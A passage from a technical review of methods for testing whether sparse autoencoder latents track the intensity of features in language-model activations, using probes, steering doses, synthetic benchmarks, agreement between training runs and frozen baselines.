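Choosing latents by linear correlation hides this arrangement. A latent with the values 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 at five equally spaced levels has a correlation of exactly zero with the level. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* describes the same problem for individual neurons. In each of 17 language models, the best number-tuned neuron had a correlation between 0.68 and 0.98 on data not used to choose it. But ranking neurons by linear correlation found only those whose response kept rising or falling, and missed those that peaked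 at a particular number.

The tester should therefore draw a curve for each of the most active latents before choosing one. If the curves peak in different places, the tester should then predict the attribute from the whole group and test the prediction on the second set. Bhalla and colleagues found it easier to group latents for the same attribute by when they fire than by how similar their decoder directions are or how strongly their values correlate. They compared these methods on only nine latents, so the ranking may not hold more widely.

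### Probe outputs as a reference

A probe gives the tester a reference value for any text, including texts that nobody has rated. A logistic probe learns from yes-or-no labels and computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, w·x + b. This sum is the probe's log-odds, and a further step converts it into a probability. Latent values should be compared with the log-odds:

| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
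|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

If a latent's value equals the probe's log-odds, plotting it against the probe's probability gives a curve that steepens near 1, so the tester would report a bend that comes only from the choice of axis. The slope isn't meaningful whether the axis is probability or log-odds. When a probe separates its training examples perfectly, doubling all its weights still lowers the loss, so the scale of its output depends on when training stops or how strongly training penalises large weights.

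A regression probe is trained on graded ratings, so it avoids the conversion, but its predictions span a narrower range than the ratings. If it explains half the variance in the ratings, its average prediction rises by only half a point for each one-point increase in the rating.

Many published tests instead use latent values as the probe's input. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trains a logistic probe on a single latent's value to predict whether a known feature is present. An on/off latent can get a perfect score on this test, so the score doesn't show whether latent values match the feature's intensity.

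The bigger problem with a probe is that it uses any information that improves its predictions, including correlated attributes. Suppose positivity and politeness each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 in the training texts. The activation contains politeness exactly, but positivity only with added noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of positivity gives the noisy reading a weight of 0.39 and politeness 0.37, so making a text one unit more polite raises the probe's output almost as much as making it one unit more positive.

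A latent that outputs only the noisy reading is the better measure of positivity once the two attributes no longer vary together. The table shows each measure's correlation with true positivity, ignoring the latent's cut-off at zero.

| | Attributes correlated at 0.6 | Attributes independent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Latent | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On texts like its training texts, the probe measures positivity more accurately than the latent, so a tester would probably attribute any disagreement to an error in the latent. But the probe is less accurate than the latent on texts where politeness and positivity vary independently. Disagreement alone can't show which one is wrong, because shrinkage in the latent and politeness in the probe could produce the same gap. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right either, because both values come from the same activation and could agree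 because the latent has mixed in politeness too.

A latent and a probe may also disagree because they divide activation space differently. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, as a linear probe does. A TopK latent fires only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so its boundary depends on the angles between its direction and those of the other latents. If no flat boundary can separate the region an attribute occupies, a TopK latent might track the attribute even though a linear probe fails.

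Testing the probe on planted data first would show how far to trust it. The tester trains it on yes-or-no labels for a planted feature, then plots its log-odds against the known intensity. With the other features fixed, each unit of intensity adds w·dᵢ to the log-odds, so the relationship is linear by construction. The scatter around the line shows how much the other features affect the probe. The scatter should be larger for features that often occur together, and drawing those features independently in the test samples shows how much the probe relied on the co-occurring ones.

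A probe that detects a feature well may still measure its intensity poorly. On SynthSAEBench, probes detect features very well, but a plain projection onto a feature's direction gives only a rough estimate of its intensity. If a trained probe estimates intensity no better than that projection, it can't serve as the standard for judging a latent's values.

In a real model, the tester can settle some disagreements between a latent and a probe with new texts. For example, if the probe scores polite complaints as positive and the latent doesn't, human ratings of those complaints show which is closer to what readers perceive.

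### Evidence and intensity

A latent may have a good reason to follow log-odds and not the intensity that people perceive. The argument is clearest for an SAE trained just before a language model's output. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If the final normalisation has little effect, a latent with value a adds a fixed multiple of a to each logit, ℓ_A for token A and ℓ_B for token B. The log-odds of A against B are then

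log(P_A/P_B) = a(ℓ_A − ℓ_B) + r

where r is the contribution of everything else. With ℓ_A − ℓ_B = 0.69, each extra unit of a doubles the odds. Training rewards accurate probabilities, so the most useful value of a is the one that gets these odds right, and that depends on how much evidence the text contains.

Two texts can rank one way by evidence and the opposite way by intensity. Suppose a model predicts whether a reviewer will recommend a restaurant. One review mentions good soup, kind staff and a quiet room, and each remark triples the odds of a recommendation. Together they multiply the odds by 27, adding ln 27 ≈ 3.3 to the log-odds. Another review only calls the soup superb, which multiplies the odds by 10 and adds 2.3 to the log-odds. Readers might well find the second review more positive, but a latent that tracks the evidence would be higher for the first.

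Theoretical work supports a more general version of this argument. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) assume that discrete concepts generate the text. They show that, under further conditions, a model trained to predict the next token learns representations that approximate the log-probabilities of these concepts given the context, up to a linear transformation. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar result and uses it as the basis for extracting concepts.

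The linear transformation can mix the log-probabilities of many concepts, and the theory doesn't guarantee that one latent will isolate one of them. Discrete concepts also don't fit graded attributes well. If the concept is a star rating, the model could put all its probability on three stars or split it equally between one and five. The expected rating is 3 in both cases, but the log-probabilities are different.

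The argument is weaker in the middle of a deep model, because later layers can make a latent's contribution nonlinear in a. Even at the output, a single latent isn't enough for some attributes. The odds that a text describes a shop as "open" rather than "closed" rise in the morning and fall in the evening. A latent whose value grew steadily with the hour couldn't produce this pattern, because a(ℓ_A − ℓ_B) changes in only one direction as a increases. The model would need at least one more latent, which is another way an attribute can be spread over several latents.

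A latent whose values depart from human ratings may still accurately measure the model's evidence. A tester can check this by including items on which the ratings and the evidence differ, such as several mild compliments and a single strong one, and plotting the latent against both the ratings and the log-odds of a relevant next word. The plots show which of the two the latent follows more closely.

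### Adding a known dose

Adding a vector to real activations gives the tester back some of the control that planted data offered. The tester adds t·v to an activation x for several doses t, where v is a unit vector, and records how the latent's value changes. The original amount of the feature is still unknown, so only the differences between doses are exact.

Most of the resulting curve follows from the encoder's formula. If the latent's encoder direction has an inner product of 0.8 with v, a dose of 5 raises the pre-activation by 0.8 × 5 = 4. The response of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent must therefore be a straight line wherever the latent is active, so a straight line is no evidence that the latent measures natural intensities. The test is more informative about cut-offs. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 3 and an initial pre-activation of 1 stays at zero until the dose reaches 2.5, then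 jumps to about 3. In a TopK SAE, the test shows how large a dose the latent needs to enter the top k.

The result also depends on where v comes from. Using the latent's own decoder direction only tests the SAE against itself. A probe's direction is more independent, but it includes any correlated attributes the probe used. If the SAE scales its inputs to length 1, the dose also changes the values of unrelated latents, so the tester has to undo the scaling here too.

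Some studies instead measure how steering strength affects the model's output. Wu and colleagues combined the decoder directions of selected latents into one vector per emotion and added it at strengths of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 while the model wrote sentences about 400 neutral words. In both models, a separate classifier's score for the intended emotion rose with the strength. This supports using those directions for steering, but it doesn't test whether the latents themselves would take values of 5 or 20 on text with that much emotion.

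Doses in raw units aren't comparable between models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that the length of a fixed dose, as a fraction of the activation's length, varies irregularly with model size in Qwen3. In raw units, the dose's effect seemed to grow steadily with model size, which could be mistaken for a new ability of larger models. Given the typical activation lengths in *Steering grids*, a dose of 10 is 0.6% of the activation's length in the Qwen model and 29% in the Llama model. A tester should report both the raw dose and this fraction, and keep doses within the range of readings along v that ordinary text produces.

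## What synthetic results say about real models

A test on synthetic data shows how well latent values match feature intensities in activations that the tester designed. Users want to know how well they match in a language model, and applying the test result there requires a further argument.

### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. Its features are linear by construction, while those in a language model may be only roughly linear, so they argue that an architecture that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a language model. No SAE recovers the planted features perfectly, so nonlinear features can't be the only reason SAEs do badly on language models.

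The argument applies only when an SAE fails the synthetic test. A pass shows that an SAE can succeed when activations have the form it assumes, but a language model's activations may not have that form. ConSDL, which trains without an encoder, recovered planted features almost perfectly. On four vision and language models, Choi and colleagues could only compare training runs with each other, and the values of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78. They suggest that real activations may contain more concepts than synthetic ones, have more uneven concept frequencies, or depart from the linear form.

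Failure on synthetic data suggests failure on real activations only if the synthetic data is easier in every way that matters. Its linearity makes it easier, but other settings could make it harder, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know the right number of features or the right levels of correlation and superposition. Korznikov and colleagues used independent features and expect that a more realistic setting would only be harder. That may be true of correlations, but in their data, more realistic frequencies helped three of the four architectures.

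Choi and colleagues' full results show that uneven feature frequencies can raise or lower the score. The table gives the coefficient correlation of their TopK SAEs. In the last column, a feature's probability is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its frequency rank.

| Planted features | Equal frequencies | Very uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.862 | 0.578 |
| 6,144 | 0.611 | 0.328 |
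| 9,216 | 0.048 | 0.230 |
| 12,288 | 0.023 | 0.141 |

Nobody knows which cell is closest to a language model, so a low score in one of them is weak evidence against TopK.

For latent values, the spread of intensities matters at least as much. On SynthSAEBench, among samples where a feature is present, the projection onto the feature's true direction has a correlation of only about 0.5 with the feature's intensity. If the interference stayed the same but intensities were spread evenly between 0 and 5, the correlation would be √(2.08/(2.08 + 0.87)) = 0.84. A latent that computes this projection would therefore score poorly on the first dataset and fairly well on the second.

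Matching a real model's average activation length doesn't determine the relative spread of feature intensities. SynthSAEBench activations have about the same average length as those in layer 10 of Pythia-160M. Ignoring overlap, 34 active features with a mean intensity of 4.5 and a relative spread of 0.13 give a length of about √(34 × 4.5² × 1.017) = 26.5. Changing the mean to 3.93 and the relative spread to 0.58 gives about the same length.

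A failure on synthetic data is stronger evidence about real models when it persists across a range of settings, or when the tester can trace it to a cause that doesn't depend on those settings. The shift of λ/2 under an L1 penalty follows from the loss, whatever the number of features, so it should appear in a language model too. There is no similar reason to expect a coefficient correlation of 0.86 elsewhere.

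### Patterns that appear in both

SynthSAEBench reproduces patterns that researchers had already found in language models, which is the best evidence that it resembles one. Matryoshka SAEs do well on measures of latent quality but reconstruct poorly, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on latent quality. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform almost equally well. Raising L0 improves recall and lowers precision. Supervised probes detect features better than SAEs, with an F1 of 0.974 compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

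Some of this agreement was likely from the start, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included correlation and hierarchy after earlier work had shown that both cause problems for SAEs. The same pattern can also have different causes in real models. An SAE on a language model might perform worse than a probe because the concept is nonlinear, which can't happen on the benchmark. The two F1 averages also cover slightly different features, since only the probes were limited to the 4,096 most common ones.

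More importantly, these patterns all concern detection, directions or reconstruction. An SAE whose latents only switched on and off could reproduce the F1 gap exactly, so the gap is not evidence that response curves transfer to real models.

Refitting raises the latent values of L1 SAEs but leaves the average for TopK SAEs almost unchanged, both in the small planted network that Bal tested and in the language models that Gao and colleagues tested. This supports applying synthetic findings about shrinkage to real models, but not assuming that the amount of shrinkage will be the same.

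### Checking benchmarks against planted features

Planted data can also test whether measures of SAE quality are reliable. SAEBench is a widely used suite of measures for SAEs trained on language models, where the true features are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) built synthetic versions of three of its measures and applied them to 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. A good measure should rank these SAEs in roughly the same order as their decoder cosine scores or their F1.

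- Sparse probing trains a classifier on the few latents that best predict a concept.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures whether this damages that probe more than related ones.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a probe on examples where two attributes always occur together, such as "doctor" and "male". It then removes latents linked to the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

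The table shows Spearman correlations for features common enough that the SAEs should have learned them.

| Measure | Latents used or removed | With decoder cosine score | With F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

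Sparse probing did best, but with 16 latents almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though their decoder cosine scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also included an artificial SAE with 4,096 of the true directions and exactly the right latent values. When 10 latents were removed, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

On the language model Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents removed fell during training, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. This agrees with the result on planted data for SCR, but less well for TPP, whose correlation with decoder cosine on planted data was highest when 500 latents were removed. Results on planted data also depend on the generator. Across variants of SynthSAEBench, SCR's correlation with decoder cosine ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though Chanin ran each variant only once, so part of that range may be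 noise.

This study doesn't check any measure against intensity, but its perfect SAE could be used to do so. A tester could add two altered copies of this SAE, one that outputs a constant whenever a feature is present and one that subtracts 0.2 from every value. A measure that gives the constant copy and the original the same score can't measure intensity. Sparse probing for a single feature's presence would fail this check because it would give both a perfect score.

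### Agreement between training runs

When the true intensities are unknown, a tester can still train the same SAE several times from different random starting weights and compare the runs. Choi and colleagues match the latents of two runs by decoder direction and compute the Pearson correlation between the values of each matched pair. On planted data, where the true values are known, the correlation between agreement across runs and recovery of the truth was 0.99 for latent values and 0.90 for decoder directions, measured across methods and settings.

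They recommend agreement as a complementary measure for real models but note that it doesn't establish recovery by itself. The 0.99 also comes from SAEs of very different quality, from ones that recovered almost nothing to ConSDL, which recovered almost everything. It shows that agreement can identify SAEs that failed to learn the features, but not that it can detect intensity errors in SAEs that did learn them.

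Agreement between runs reveals only errors that differ between them. Suppose intensities have variance 1 and each latent value adds an error with variance 0.25 that is unrelated to the intensity. The values from two runs correlate at 1/1.25 = 0.80 if their errors are independent, and at 1 if they make the same error on every sample. In both cases, each run's correlation with the true intensity is 1/√1.25 = 0.89.

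Shrinkage is an error that training runs share, and comparing them doesn't reveal it. Every run that learns the right direction lowers the values of an isolated feature by the same amount, so the values from any two such runs have a correlation of 1 and a difference of zero. Training more runs doesn't help, since they all minimise the same loss.

Two latents can also share interference. If they project onto the same direction, their values match on every sample, however much other features distort those values.

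An experiment on the vision model CLIP fits this account. Choi and colleagues got an agreement of 0.72 using sparse coding with an L1 penalty, 0.70 when they added refitting to correct the shrinkage, and 0.66 when they also added the penalty on similar directions. The last version had almost no duplicate latents, while the first had more than 9,000 among 12,288. Each version learned its own dictionary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shrinkage, but the version with the highest agreement clearly didn't have the best dictionary.

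A tester can detect shrinkage by training two SAEs with different penalties λ. For an isolated feature at intensity 1, the latent value is 0.8 with λ = 0.4 and 0.6 with λ = 0.8. Extending the line through these points back to λ = 0 gives 1, the true intensity. This works only if both SAEs learn the same direction and both latents fire, so the tester should check those conditions first.

Low agreement between runs is more informative than high agreement. If two latents' values correlate at r, their correlations with the same true intensity can't both exceed √((1 + r)/2). ConSDL averaged 0.78 on real models, so its limit is 0.94. The six SAE methods in the comparison averaged about 0.57, calculated from the reported improvement of 35.9%, so their limit is 0.89. There is no matching lower limit, because two runs can agree perfectly on something unrelated to the feature.

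### An audit of concepts in GPT-2

Bal applied the check for silent latents from the small planted network to a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2-small. For each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, and used the difference between the two sets' average last-token activations as the concept's direction. Because this is only a rough estimate, Bal lowered the cosine similarity required for a match from 0.90 to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched latents never fired on its concept's prompts.

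This confirms that a latent can look like a match but not fire in a real model too, but seven cases are too few to estimate how often that happens. One case in seven gives a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to 58%. Eight prompts are also too few to rule out that the latent sometimes fires on the concept, since a latent that fired on a fifth of the concept's occurrences would miss all eight about 17% of the time. The latent in this case might also fire on an earlier token or point the opposite way, since the matching again ignored the sign.

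The SAE may still have learned the 76 concepts without a match, because the estimated directions could be wrong. Bal also found that when a larger share of the prompts followed one template with different country names, fewer concepts had a match and more concepts shared the same latent.

In the audit, Bal also set matched latents to zero. The median effect on words related to the concept was only 1.6 times the effect on words for the other concepts, compared with 134 times for the well-trained SAE on planted data. Bal warns against directly comparing the rates of silent latents in the two settings, and the same caution applies to these ratios. Because the prompts either contain a concept or lack it, none of these results can show whether a latent's value rises with the amount of the concept.

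### Random baselines in language models

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores when training can't freely change some of its parts. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they trained some SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random values and others with encoder directions frozen at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

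The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing copies latent values from one prompt to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
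| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model could also label the soft-frozen latents (0.88) almost as accurately as the trained ones (0.90). The paper concludes that high scores on these measures don't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The claim compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline came close on all of them. Over three random seeds, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Three seeds may be too few to detect real differences in the remaining comparisons.

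The soft-frozen SAE is also only partly random, because its encoder is free to learn and its decoder can move a little from its random starting directions. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature. A decoder direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with the feature. For an isolated feature at intensity c, the latent value that reconstructs best is then 0.6c. Such a latent would rank intensities perfectly but have a slope of 0.6 instead of 1, so the soft-frozen SAE's good scores may partly reflect learning.

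Korznikov and colleagues also found that frozen TopK SAEs competed well with the trained version on real activations, and took this as a sign that TopK's success on planted data was an artifact of the simple setup. That doesn't follow, because measures on which a frozen SAE competes well with a trained one can't show whether the trained one has learned the right features. They themselves describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs.

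None of the four measures tests intensity, but the baselines would be useful in a test that does. For example, someone scoring latents against graded sentiment should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of latent, on a frozen SAE. If the frozen SAE does equally well on new items, the trained SAE's score is not evidence that training found a sentiment feature.

### What each test can show

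The table covers the main tests for planted data and real models. Even when a test could have refuted a claim, passing it doesn't prove the claim.

| Test | Claim it can support | Claim it can refute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted intensities, one feature at a time | The latent has the right response curve for an isolated feature | Other features cause all of the latent's errors | How the latent responds in mixtures |
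| Planted intensities in mixtures | Values follow intensity under these settings | Linear features are enough for this SAE to measure intensity | Whether a language model has similar settings |
| Refitting | The active latents' values are about as good as possible for reconstruction | The encoder already gives the best values for its active latents | How far the values are from the true intensities |
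| Sparse probing | A few latents together detect a concept | These latents contain enough information to detect the concept | Whether their values measure its amount |
| Agreement between runs | Training gives reproducible values | Every run measures the feature accurately | Errors that all runs share |
| Firing on prompts with a concept | The latent responds to the concept | The latent detects the concept reliably | Whether its value rises with the amount |
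| Frozen SAEs | Training improves the score | A high score alone proves that the SAE learned the features | Whether the trained latents are correct |
| Graded attributes or probe outputs | The latent ranks new items by the attribute | The latent follows this measure of the attribute | The correct slope and zero point, and which measure is wrong when they disagree |
| A known dose of a direction | The latent responds to that direction above a certain cut-off | The latent ignores that direction | Whether natural text produces the same response |
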